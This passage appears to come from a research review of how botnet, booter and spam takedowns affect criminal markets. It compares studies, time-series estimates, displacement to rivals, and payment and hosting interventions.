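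Bitsight had been intercepting the commands that Aisuru's operators sent to infected devices. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports an average of 1,559 attack commands a day before the seizure, falling to zero overnight. Bitsight saw no more until it obtained a new sample of the malware about three weeks later, on 15 April, so the operators may have resumed somewhat earlier. After that, the average was 521 a day, about a third of the old level, with repeated outages lasting several days.

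If vulnerable devices were scarce, rivals should have grown at Aisuru's expense. Several botnets had copied Kimwolf's method since January and were competing for the same devices, but there is very little evidence that any of them gained from the seizure. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* mentions a new botnet of TV boxes, which Nokia's researchers had already reported the day before the seizure. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* described another, with more than 100,000 devices active each day. That is about 3 per cent of three million devices, and nothing links GreedyRat's boxes to Kimwolf's.

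Police could help to settle this by sharing any lists of infected addresses they find on the seized servers. Researchers could compare those lists with the addresses that contact rival botnets over the next few days. They would need to do it quickly because home internet addresses change.

The old operators were also looking for new devices. At the end of June, Bitsight saw them using machines infected with Aisuru to search for TV boxes with an exposed debugging tool, which let them install proxy software. On 7 July, it saw Kimwolf being used the same way, through the same server. CyberInsider reported that Canadian police had arrested a man in May whom American prosecutors accuse of operating Kimwolf, so somebody else was probably still running it. A stealthier version of Kimwolf is weaker evidence of a recovery, because Unit 42 researchers found it on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure.

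### Several infections on one machine

McMillan writes that devices such as routers and cameras can often join only one botnet at a time. But in a July 2026 study of proxy botnets, Lumen often found several operators' malware on the same device. For instance, malware from the G3Proxy botnet commonly appeared on Android devices alongside malware from Popa, which belonged to a different proxy company.

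The botnets' purposes may explain the difference. A denial-of-service attack can take up a device's whole connection, so two attackers would interfere with each other. Proxy customers need much less bandwidth, and several services can share the same connection. Loader operators sell access to their infected machines, and some copies of Dridex even installed rival banking malware. If competitors already share a machine, removing one doesn't free it for the others.

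Proxy operators also don't seem to be short of devices. Lumen tracks more than 30 malicious proxy botnets, which together have close to 20 million addresses a day, and says that operators have little trouble acquiring more. An operator who can easily infect new TV boxes has little need to take over a competitor's.

Google's action in January 2026 against IPIDEA, one of the largest proxy services, is a partial test of the theory of competitive release, which predicts that other proxy botnets would grow. IPIDEA recovered within hours but lost about a quarter of its infected devices for months. Popa, another proxy botnet, also lost about 15 per cent and never fully recovered. A third, Jaguar, shrank between February and May. Lumen thinks this was probably because the action disrupted the way Jaguar's malware spread. Kookeey, a fourth, lost nothing.

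This is an imperfect test because IPIDEA kept most of its devices and had outgrown its old size by early July, but it suggests that these botnets depend on one another more than they compete. They resell access to each other's machines, and at least some seem to rely on the same means of distribution, so an action against one can hurt several.

### Cleaning machines and fixing the flaw

Removing the malware at least stops the old operators from reclaiming the machines. In April 2021, about three months after taking over Emotet's control servers, police used them to delete the malware from infected computers, so its operators later had to rebuild the botnet from machines infected with Trickbot.

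The deletion did less to keep out rivals. Trickbot was probably already on some of the computers, and the command removed only Emotet. It also didn't stop people from opening malicious attachments, so any group with a convincing email could infect the same computers the next day. For malware that spreads by email, the number of machines a group can infect depends more on how many people open its attachments than on how many machines a competitor already controls.

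Cleaning without patching achieves even less on routers and cameras. If the old malware was blocking competitors, deleting it could make the device easier to infect. Cutting off the operators but leaving the malware in place might keep rivals out, but only until the device restarts.

Fixing the flaw without cleaning the machines leaves them infected. On 28 December 2025, IPIDEA released a fix for the flaw that had let Kimwolf through its network, but Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet* reports that millions of devices were still part of the botnet. On 2 January, the security company Synthient publicly described the flaw that Kimwolf was using. KrebsOnSecurity says this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but the copycats appeared afterwards, and some of them may have learned the method from the disclosure.

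Closing the niche therefore takes both steps, and the police can rarely do both alone. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that on 31 August 2026 investigators cut more than 15,000 computers off from the suspected Russian operators of Sality, a botnet that had existed since at least 2003. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* adds that the longer job of finding and cleaning those computers was only beginning. Millions of cheap TV boxes have no clean state to restore because they come with proxy malware already installed. Hackread advises owners of a suspicious box to stop using it or destroy it.

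## Whether total spam and attack volumes recover

Figures for a single brand can make a takedown look more successful than it was. If a thousand customers scatter among a dozen rivals, no rival may grow noticeably. Counting all spam or all denial-of-service attacks avoids this problem, because an attack counts the same whoever launched it. Researchers can't count them all, but they have tracked large samples of both for years. After most of the takedowns they studied, the total returned to or exceeded its expected level within about ten weeks.

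Researchers can also estimate the refill ratio from total volume. If police shut a service responsible for 40 per cent of all attacks and the total falls 30 per cent below forecast, rivals have made up 10 of the missing 40 percentage points, a ratio of 0.25. If the total is only 10 per cent below forecast six weeks later, the ratio has risen to 0.75. This assumes that the old service stays shut, since otherwise some of the recovery comes from that service rather than from rivals.

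### Comparing the total with a forecast

Spam and attack volumes can rise or fall without a takedown, so researchers use an interrupted time series to compare what happened after the takedown with a forecast of what would have happened without it. They estimate the trend and seasonal pattern from a long run of weekly counts, then add a term to the model that applies from the takedown until some weeks later. The size of that term is the gap between the actual counts and the forecast.

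Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that booter attacks grew by about 1 per cent a week between 2016 and 2019. If attacks had stayed flat for ten weeks after a takedown, a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect, but an interrupted time series would have shown attacks about 10 per cent below forecast by the tenth week.

Researchers use this method when they have no control group. This is the case with booters, because customers anywhere in the world may hear about a takedown. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the takedown and that nothing else changed at the same time. If spam fell because a prolific spammer went on holiday that week, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the drop to the takedown.

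### Twelve spam takedowns

The largest study of spam takedowns is *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015). It used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used, so anything sent to them was spam. Over ten years, the trap received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses. The researchers traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and week, they divided the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers. This ratio, which they called "wickedness", is roughly the share of a provider's customers whose computers were sending spam.

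For a single takedown, their model looks like this:

ln W(t) = a · ln W(t−1) + other factors + β₀B₀ + β₁B₁ + … + β₆B₆

W(t) is a provider's wickedness in week t, and the other factors include the country's wealth and the provider's position in the internet's network. B₀ is 1 in the week of the takedown and 0 in every other week, B₁ is 1 a week later, and so on. The number a is very close to 1, so the model expects each week to look much like the last, and each β measures an extra rise or fall in that week. Adding them up gives the total effect:

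Cumulative change = exp(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1

Edwards and colleagues counted a β as zero if it was not statistically significant.

The first takedown in the study was of McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Its internet providers cut it off in November 2008. The number of machines sending spam fell by 17.4 per cent in the first week (β₀ was about −0.191, and exp(−0.191) − 1 ≈ −0.174). After six weeks the coefficients added up to about +0.369, a net rise of 44.6 per cent, or 75 per cent from the first week's low point.

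| Takedown | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Nov 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | Dec 2009 | Control servers taken over | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | Mar 2010 | Communications cut | No clear change | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | Oct 2010 | Closed by its owners | No clear change | +6.1% |
| Bredolab (overlaps with Spamit.com) | Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
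| Rustock | Mar 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood (overlaps with Rustock) | Apr 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | Sep 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | Apr 2012 | Communications cut | No clear change | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | Jun 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum (overlaps with Hermes-Carberp) | Jul 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
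| Virut | Jan 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Spam fell in the first week after six of the twelve takedowns. It was still down after six weeks in only three cases, Bredolab, Rustock and Waledac, and the Waledac effect was small. Six weeks is a short time to call an effect lasting, but the researchers found no significant changes later than that.

Even the two best results are uncertain. Police acted against Bredolab four weeks after the closure of Spamit.com, which had paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, and the model can't separate the effects of the two events. The Rustock seizure came four weeks before the action against Coreflood, after which spam rose, so some of the benefit may soon have disappeared. Both takedowns happened around the start of a long decline in spam, which the model dates to December 2010. Edwards and colleagues think takedowns were probably not the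 main cause of this decline, and point to better spam filters and pressure on the banks that handled spammers' payments. The decline may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns.

### Why spam sometimes rose above its old level

If rivals replaced everything a takedown removed, spam would return to its earlier level and the six-week figure would be about zero. After Virut it was +113.8 per cent. Removing one botnet seems unlikely to have doubled the world's spamming machines, although rivals may have overshot as they competed for the vacant business. The model has no term for the season or for other worldwide events, such as an unrelated botnet starting a large campaign in the same month. Spam had also fallen a long way by 2013, so a modest number of extra machines would have produced a large percentage increase.

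After the Mariposa takedown, the old operators are a more likely explanation for the increase in spam than rivals. They soon regained control of the botnet and used it to attack several internet providers, which Edwards and colleagues think could be related to the increase. In the other cases, the data don't show whether returning operators, existing rivals or newcomers caused the recovery, because the trap recorded where spam came from but not which botnet sent it.

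The researchers also ran the model separately for different parts of the world. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam from South America had fallen significantly, while spam from other regions had risen. After the Bredolab action, spam fell worldwide but nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. The researchers suggest that botnets may move to new countries when a takedown removes their machines in old ones, which would be geographic displacement. But they didn't test this, and each national figure comes from only a handful of providers. The number of spamming machines at a single provider can change enormously without any takedown. At one provider in Pakistan, the number rose more than 800-fold in a week in April 2011.

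### McColo from a British mail server

A single spam trap may miss a lot of spam. Edwards and colleagues admit that theirs may reflect "only a few unsophisticated spam gangs". The trap's figures broadly match those of Spamhaus until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise that does not appear in the trap's data.

Estimates of how much spam fell after the McColo shutdown depend on the data used. News reports at the time said worldwide spam fell by as much as two-thirds, compared with 17 per cent in the trap data. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary email stayed fairly steady, while spam dropped sharply after the disconnection and varied much less from day to day. Clayton thought the earlier swings came from a small number of very large senders that had now stopped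 sending.

The size of the drop depended on how the provider detected spam. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected 900,000 emails on some days because the recipients did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day for this reason. Spam from blacklisted addresses also fell by more than the total, so a company that relied on blacklists would have caught a smaller share of its spam, even as the total fell.

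The difference between Clayton's data and the trap's is hard to explain. The trap study counted machines rather than messages, but it reports that counting messages gave nearly the same results. The trap may have received little of its mail from McColo's botnets, which would mean its figures understate the initial fall. Clayton's data end 13 days after the disconnection, too soon to measure the recovery, though he cites Google's figures as evidence that the drop was temporary.

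### The booter seizures of December 2018

On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domain names, which took seven working booters offline. Collier and colleagues measured the effect on reflected UDP attacks, a common type of booter attack named after the internet protocol it exploits. In these attacks, a booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so that the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. The researchers used honeypots that imitated these servers and recorded who the victims were.

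Attacks fell by about 32 per cent after the December takedown (the coefficient was −0.393, and exp(−0.393) − 1 ≈ −0.32), with a margin of error from 27 to 37 per cent. The drop lasted ten weeks. Attacks on the United States fell by 49 per cent and attacks on Britain by 27 per cent, but attacks on France hardly changed, perhaps because French customers use French-language booters that the FBI had left alone. This pattern is evidence that the takedown had some effect, since an unrelated worldwide drop would probably have reached France too.

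Narrower police action had a shorter effect. In April 2018 police in several countries seized Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators. Starting two weeks later, attacks were down 21 per cent for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation. The longest effect came after October 2016, when Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised. Attacks were 30 per cent below forecast for 13 weeks.

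To build their model, Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks were well below the expected level, added a term for each, and linked the periods to events in the news. This makes chance matches more likely than if they had chosen the events first. They also say the drops may have causes they don't know about.

An earlier drop makes the December result harder to interpret. From 24 October 2018, attacks were 40 per cent below forecast for eight weeks. The researchers linked this to the sentencing of one of the creators of the Mirai botnet, but thought other events might also have been disrupting the market. The eight weeks ended on 19 December, the day of the FBI's announcement. By these estimates, attacks were further below forecast before the takedown than after it. The takedown may have prolonged a slump that would otherwise have ended.

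### No fall at the victims' end

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same takedown and found no relief for victims. The researchers used traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks connect to one another. They first bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters so that they could recognise the traffic. They then compared the 30 days before the seizure with the 30 days after it, and did the same with 40-day periods.

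Requests to the servers that reflect attacks fell steeply. At the exchange, traffic to one kind of reflector dropped to about 23 per cent of its previous level. But neither the traffic from reflectors to victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. Kopp and colleagues conclude that seizing booters' websites leaves the reflectors online for others to use. Some of the missing requests may also have come from booters scanning for new reflectors. That scanning would stop when a booter closed, but stopping it would not reduce attacks.

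Collier and colleagues suggest that the other group found a smaller effect because it studied only a few months and ignored the seasons. The autumn slump may be a better explanation. The 40 days before the seizure fall entirely within it, so the other group compared one low period with another. If so, the two groups agree about what happened to attacks but disagree about what would have happened without the FBI's seizure. The case for a 32 per cent effect then depends on the forecast that attacks would have recovered in late December.

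### One large booter left

About three-quarters of booters display a running total of their attacks to impress customers. Collier and colleagues collected these totals every week to count each booter's attacks. The counts could be false, but they fell at the same times as the honeypot figures and passed several statistical tests for invented data.

Attack volumes fell sharply after the seizures, recovered slightly and then levelled off until March 2019. Before the takedown, three large booters shared the market with many small ones. Two of the three closed, and the survivor ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Its share would have risen even if it had gained no customers, but the researchers saw that it also gained business from its rivals' closures. Some small booters gained business too, though less, and the new customers sometimes overwhelmed them so that they stopped working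 properly.

Growth resumed in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Existing rivals and newcomers also contributed to the recovery. From March on, the booters' own attack totals kept rising while reflected attacks levelled off. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to botnets, which can attack victims directly. Counting only reflected attacks would have made the takedown look more successful than it was.

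### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

Police tried again four years later, in a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. The police also set up fake booter sites and bought search adverts to deter customers.

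*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed both waves. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used a nearly identical name, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. The other 23 never returned. At least two of their operators tried to sell their domains and source code or looked for freelance programming work.

The booters that returned got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized sites had, so a list of brands back online would have been a very poor guide to how much business had recovered.

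The researchers measured attacks using two sets of honeypots (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from NETSCOUT's customers, and the booters' own totals. The percentages below are converted from the researchers' coefficients in the same way as for 2018. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Source | Attacks a week, before and after December 2022 | First wave, Dec 2022 | Christmas 2021, no takedown | Second wave, May 2023 |
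|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% | +27%* |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%* | −33%* |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% | +3%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1%* | −20% | +3%* |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%* | 0%* |

Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent in the first wave, for at most about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their earlier level. The fall was clear for UDP attacks, which booters commonly use, but not for TCP attacks, many of which come from other sources. This suggests that booters in particular were disrupted. The booters' total of 55 million attacks a week looks far too high, because even the largest seized site averaged only thousands a day. The direction of the change is therefore more useful than the numbers.

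### The Christmas problem

Police like to act against booters just before Christmas, when children are at home playing games. But attacks often fall at Christmas even without police action. In the Hopscotch and NETSCOUT data, the drop in UDP attacks around Christmas 2021 was about as large as the one after the seizures a year later. In the AmpPot data and the booters' own totals, only the 2022 drop was statistically significant.

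In *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown*, Kristoff describes the decrease in attacks after the seizures as "probable." NETSCOUT's graphs showed a sudden drop in attacks on an American broadband provider and a European hosting company at almost exactly the time of the seizures. He and his colleagues were tempted to call this incontrovertible until they saw that attacks had also declined the year before, though gradually and with no single turning point.

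The statistical model can only partly solve this problem. It covers two years and gives each Christmas its own event term, so it has little data for estimating the effect of an ordinary Christmas. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit on the combined effect of the takedown and everything else that happened that month. The seizures still probably prevented some attacks, because the drop in 2022 was sudden and four sources agree, but the reduction may have been far smaller than 20 to 40 per cent.

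### Who replaced the missing attacks

By February 2023 attacks had recovered, although half of the seized booters were gone and the rest had lost most of their visitors. Visits are an imperfect measure of attacks because a few committed customers can launch many attacks, and some use programs that order them without opening the booter's website. One customer's program kept sending requests to a seized booter for months. The returning booters could therefore have recovered a larger share of their attacks than of their visitors.

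The booters' own totals suggest that newcomers accounted for most of the recovery. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to "a scattering of smaller services", none of which won a large share of the market. Two big booters, which accounted for more than half of all reported attacks, survived both waves and kept growing at about their previous rate.

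In 2018, by contrast, a large booter had come to dominate the market. The outcomes probably differed because of which services closed. In 2018 the FBI removed two of the three leaders, leaving their customers only one other large booter to go to. In 2022 the two leaders kept running, so their customers had no reason to move. Most customers looking for a new supplier came from smaller services, and many may have already known another small booter. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site visited at least one other. A popular website that listed booters had also shut down after the first wave, making the best-known ones harder to find.

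None of this explains why the two leading booters gained so little, even though they were the obvious alternative. Their customers' fear of the police may have offset any new business. Vu and colleagues also say that some people may have switched to other attack methods instead of another booter, and the data do not follow individual customers.

Attacks recovered within six to ten weeks whether one big booter or many small ones took over the business, so victims fared much the same in both markets. A concentrated market may be easier to disrupt next time, however. Collier and colleagues expected that removing the booter with 60 per cent of the market would be unusually disruptive.

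### Why the second wave had little effect

The second wave of seizures, in May 2023, made no clear difference in any of the data. In the booters' own totals, the margin of error runs from about 9 per cent below forecast to 9 per cent above, so any effect was probably small. The honeypot data are much noisier. The AmpPot figures are consistent with anything from a drop in attacks of more than half to a slight increase, so they can't show on their own that the seizures failed.

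Police had much less to remove the second time. They seized 11 booters instead of 48, and nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in December, and most of their visitors with it. Even if all nine had closed for good, total attacks might hardly have changed. The second seizures also came in May, so there was no Christmas lull to add to their effect.

The remaining operators were also better prepared. All 11 booters returned, half within 42 hours. In the first wave, the typical operator took eight hours to get a site running after registering a new domain. The nine who lost a domain for the second time typically needed one hour. Fewer of them used American domain registrars, which the FBI can reach easily. Visits to the booters that had returned after December fell by 70 per cent but recovered in two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had driven out the least committed operators,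 leaving the ones most likely to come back. The second wave was a small action against the toughest part of the market, so it doesn't show that repeated takedowns never work.

### Takedowns since December 2024

In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users. No study like those of the 2018 and 2022 seizures seems to cover what happened next, and the security companies' figures contradict each other.

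NETSCOUT's *DDoS*, a summary of its data for late 2024, reports that the December takedowns "briefly cut attacks, but they rebounded by 81 percent", with no measurable long-term reduction. NETSCOUT doesn't say how far attacks had fallen, so the 81 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether they fully recovered. A rise of that size would return attacks to about their original level after a 45 per cent fall, but would leave them more than a quarter below it after a 60 per cent fall.

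NETSCOUT's half-yearly totals help a little. It counted 8.9 million attacks worldwide in the second half of 2024. Its *Digital Aftershocks* gives over 8 million for the first half of 2025, and its *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) gives 8,088,463 for the second half, about 9 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Comparing the same half of each year avoids the Christmas problem, but much else changed in that year, including the removal of Rapper Bot and the growth of Aisuru. The totals also cover every kind of attack, so they could easily hide a fall in booter attacks.

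DigiCert's *2025 DDoS Biannual Report* shows a much larger fall. The company recorded 15,260 attacks in the first half of 2025, 84 per cent fewer than a year earlier. It gives the police some of the credit, but also says that it had changed its settings to produce fewer nuisance alerts. An 84 per cent fall implies about 16,000 attacks a month in early 2024. But *Infrastructure Trends and Traffic Insights*, from Vercara, a security company that DigiCert owns, reports only 3,102 attacks in December 2024, 36 per cent fewer than in November, which implies about 4,900 in November. If the two reports count attacks in the same way, most of the decline came before the police acted. The police, the usual Christmas lull or both may have caused the fall in December.

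Police have since focused more on customers. FastNetMon's *Europol-backed Operation PowerOFF targets DDoS-for-hire ecosystem, contacts 75,000+ users* describes a 2026 action in which police contacted more than 75,000 people who had used booters. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on attacks.

Authorities are also still seizing websites. In September 2026 the U.S. Justice Department took down NightmareStresser (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The service had lost a domain in the 2022 seizures, but by 2026 its operators were calling it the "longest-running" of its kind on its website, and outside experts estimated that it had more than 550,000 users. This seizure should be easier to evaluate than most, because it removed one large booter more than three months before Christmas. Researchers with honeypot data could compare the following weeks with the same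 weeks in earlier years.

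## Why some gaps refill and others stay open

Booter attacks recovered within weeks of most takedowns, but rivals had only partly filled the gap left by Lumma, the leading infostealer, by the end of 2025. People who think takedowns are futile argue that criminal markets work like any other, so somebody will always meet the demand. That argument depends on five conditions:

1. Customers still want the service.
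2. They can find a substitute and trust it.
3. Rivals have spare capacity.
4. Newcomers can enter the market cheaply.
5. Hosting, ways of getting paid and vulnerable targets remain available.

A gap can refill without all five conditions being met. If rivals have enough spare capacity, they can absorb everyone displaced overnight, without newcomers. If rivals are full, newcomers can fill the gap more slowly. But if demand, trust or the means to run a business is missing, the gap stays open however many rivals there are.

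### A model with invented numbers

Suppose police remove a service with 1,000 customers. Of these, 600 look for a substitute and the other 400 give up. Rivals can take 400 customers at once, and newcomers add 50 places a week. With D for the customers seeking a substitute, R for the rivals' spare places and E for the places that newcomers add each week:

Customers served after t weeks = the smaller of D and R + E × t

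Weeks until everyone is served = (D − R) / E = (600 − 400) / 50 = 4

If every customer does the same amount of harm, the refill ratio is 0.4 on the first day and 0.6 from the fourth week. It never reaches 1, because 400 customers have left permanently.

The model leaves out people who would have joined or left the market anyway. This matters for booters because most of their customers buy a few attacks and then stop, according to *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021). Many of the 400 would have left within months even without a takedown. The long-run size of such a market depends mainly on how many new customers it attracts.

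### Police adverts and new customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Psychologists helped design them, and the agency aimed them at people aged 16 to 24.

Only people in Britain saw the adverts, so the United States can serve as a control. For *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues scaled the number of attacks on each country so that June 2016 equals 100, then measured how steeply it rose. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. The figures show where the victims were, not the customers, but the two are probably often in the same country, because most booter attacks are on gamers and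 online games usually match players with others in the same country.

While the adverts ran, attacks on Britain stopped growing but did not fall. The researchers attribute this to beginners searching for places to buy attacks, while existing customers already knew where to go and seldom searched. Growth resumed after a large spike in August 2018, and Vu and colleagues say the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed results.

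This is good evidence, but it covers only one country over six months, and other court and police action around that time might also have reduced attacks. On 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a teenager who had worked for a large booter called vDOS. After the Webstresser takedown of April 2018, police planned to visit or warn 250 of its British users. Neither event explains the result very well, because attacks on Britain were below forecast for only three weeks after the sentencing and showed no significant drop after the Webstresser takedown.

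The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, by far the cheapest intervention the researchers studied. They would probably do much less against ransomware, whose affiliates know they are breaking the law. Many booter customers are teenagers with little commitment to crime, and some believe that buying an attack is legal.

### Finding a seller and trusting it

When police seized the booter Webstresser, its customers lost their accounts and any money left in them. They had to find another booter, which they could do through Google and YouTube, and work out whether it was honest. This didn't take long, since attacks were back to their expected level within weeks.

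Police have since tried to make the search harder. Before the seizures of December 2022, the NCA set up fake booter sites that let people register and then showed them a warning. It also visited a few of those people in person. The fake sites received only 7,001 visits in about two months, although each drew roughly four times as many as a typical seized or reopened site. Interest faded after about a week.

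The NCA revealed in March 2023 that the fake booter sites existed, and this may have mattered more than the visits. Anyone looking at an unfamiliar booter now had to consider that the police might be running it, and Hack Forums users warned each other about this. But the fake sites appeared at the same time as the seizures, so their separate effect on attacks is unknown. The NCA also sent Google at least 25 requests between April and August 2024 to remove booters from its search results. Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from those results.

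Dutch police had earlier used a similar trick to collect evidence. After police closed AlphaBay, a dark-web market, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly monitoring. Vu and colleagues mention an influx but give no number. The displacement helped the police because customers trusted the obvious substitute. Customers who remember Hansa may be slower to trust the next substitute.

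Booter customers never found a real replacement for Hack Forums, which closed its booter section in October 2016 after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner. A few months later somebody set up a separate forum for booters, but it had only about 800 members and 7,000 posts when it closed in April 2018. Several successors with the same name also failed. Sellers moved to Discord and Telegram channels, most of them devoted to a single booter. More than eight years after Hack Forums closed its section, Vu and colleagues still described a market with no central meeting place.

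A forum is hard to replace because buyers and sellers each go where the others already are, and a new forum starts with neither. The closed marketplace was never replaced, but the market for attacks recovered without it, with attack numbers back at their forecast level after 13 weeks.

### The banks behind spam

Spammers who advertised pills and counterfeit software depended on credit card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes a business in which spammers sent people to a website for a commission, typically 40 per cent of each pharmacy sale, and an "affiliate programme" ran the shop, shipped the goods and took the payment. To take card payments, the programme needed an account at a bank willing to collect them for a risky business.

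Few banks were willing to handle payments for goods advertised by spam, and in 2011 three banks handled them for 95 per cent of those goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis. It also warns that closing them might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

A bank account is much harder to replace than a domain name. A programme that lost a domain could buy another in minutes for a few dollars. Finding a new bank could take weeks, and the old one might keep the money it was holding to cover refunds. Banks commonly held back 10 per cent of revenue for three to six months, so a programme could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars.

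In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines for banks that broke its rules. From that November, companies whose products were being counterfeited complained about particular accounts. An investigator would place an order, find out which bank had taken the payment, and report the account to the card network. Nearly all the reported accounts disappeared within a month.

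McCoy and colleagues tracked the effects by attempting 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes over about two years, and 429 of the orders succeeded. Whenever an account stopped appearing in their purchases, they looked at what happened to the next order.

| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
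| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

The complaints forced programmes to change banks, but most found a new one. The share that stopped taking orders was hardly higher than among accounts nobody had complained about. Even that difference is uncertain, because some programmes had learned to recognise the researchers and refuse their orders.

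For counterfeit software, by contrast, 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints had no further successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These numbers are small, but the criminals' own messages support them. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a member of a Russian-language forum announced that all such programmes had closed.

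That was an exaggeration. Two of them kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it no grounds for complaint. Still, the trade shrank drastically, and attempts to continue it through PayPal and Bitcoin apparently failed. The complaints may not have caused all of the decline, because a Latvian bank that several software programmes used also got into trouble that month in an unrelated banking crisis.

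McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because a single large manufacturer pursued every programme and then every new account. Any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. The pharmacies were more numerous, more profitable and under less consistent pressure. Many survived by lying to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010 about 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 almost 70 per cent were coded as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics.

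Staying in business became harder, however. Some pharmacies started asking new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, and one spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Another wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment processors later built more sophisticated filters and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

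The effect of payment pressure on spam itself is less certain. The ten-year study of spam takedowns dated the start of spam's long decline to December 2010, six months before Visa's new rules and almost a year before the complaints. Payment pressure may have kept spam falling, but the rules and complaints came too late to have started the decline.

Cryptocurrency has made it harder to cut off criminals' payments. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Ransomware groups collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, so no card network can cut them off. Still, investigators restricted the use of more than €41 million in criminals' cryptocurrency by flagging it during the June 2026 action against StealC and Amadey, according to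 Shadowserver.

### Hosting companies and hacked websites

Criminals who lose one hosting company can usually find another. In the second half of 2025, police took down CrazyRDP, a large Dutch host that catered to criminals. In the same months, the number of active botnet control servers fell by 76 per cent on Huawei's network, 43 per cent on Amazon's and 41 per cent on Google's. Arnold (2026), in the Spamhaus blog post *Botnet Spotlight*, attributes these falls to better handling of complaints but expects control servers to move elsewhere rather than go into "a lasting decline". Their numbers had already risen sharply at three other legitimate hosts.

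Arnold also listed companies that criminals could use in place of CrazyRDP. One was Virtualine, where German investigators found StealC's rebuilt network ten months later. Arnold argues that the closures should continue because each one pushes more criminals onto fewer hosts, which makes the remaining hosts more rewarding targets. Many of these hosts also keep their equipment in Western countries, within reach of the police.

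Police can also remove the places where criminals find victims. Gootloader, a program that gave ransomware attackers access to computers, spread through hacked WordPress sites that its operators pushed up the search rankings. The Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports that investigators took down 14 servers that November, seized 218 domain names and cleaned 681 websites. Cleaning a website also denies it to rivals, but only while it stays clean. Authorities therefore told WordPress users to change their passwords and fix known flaws.

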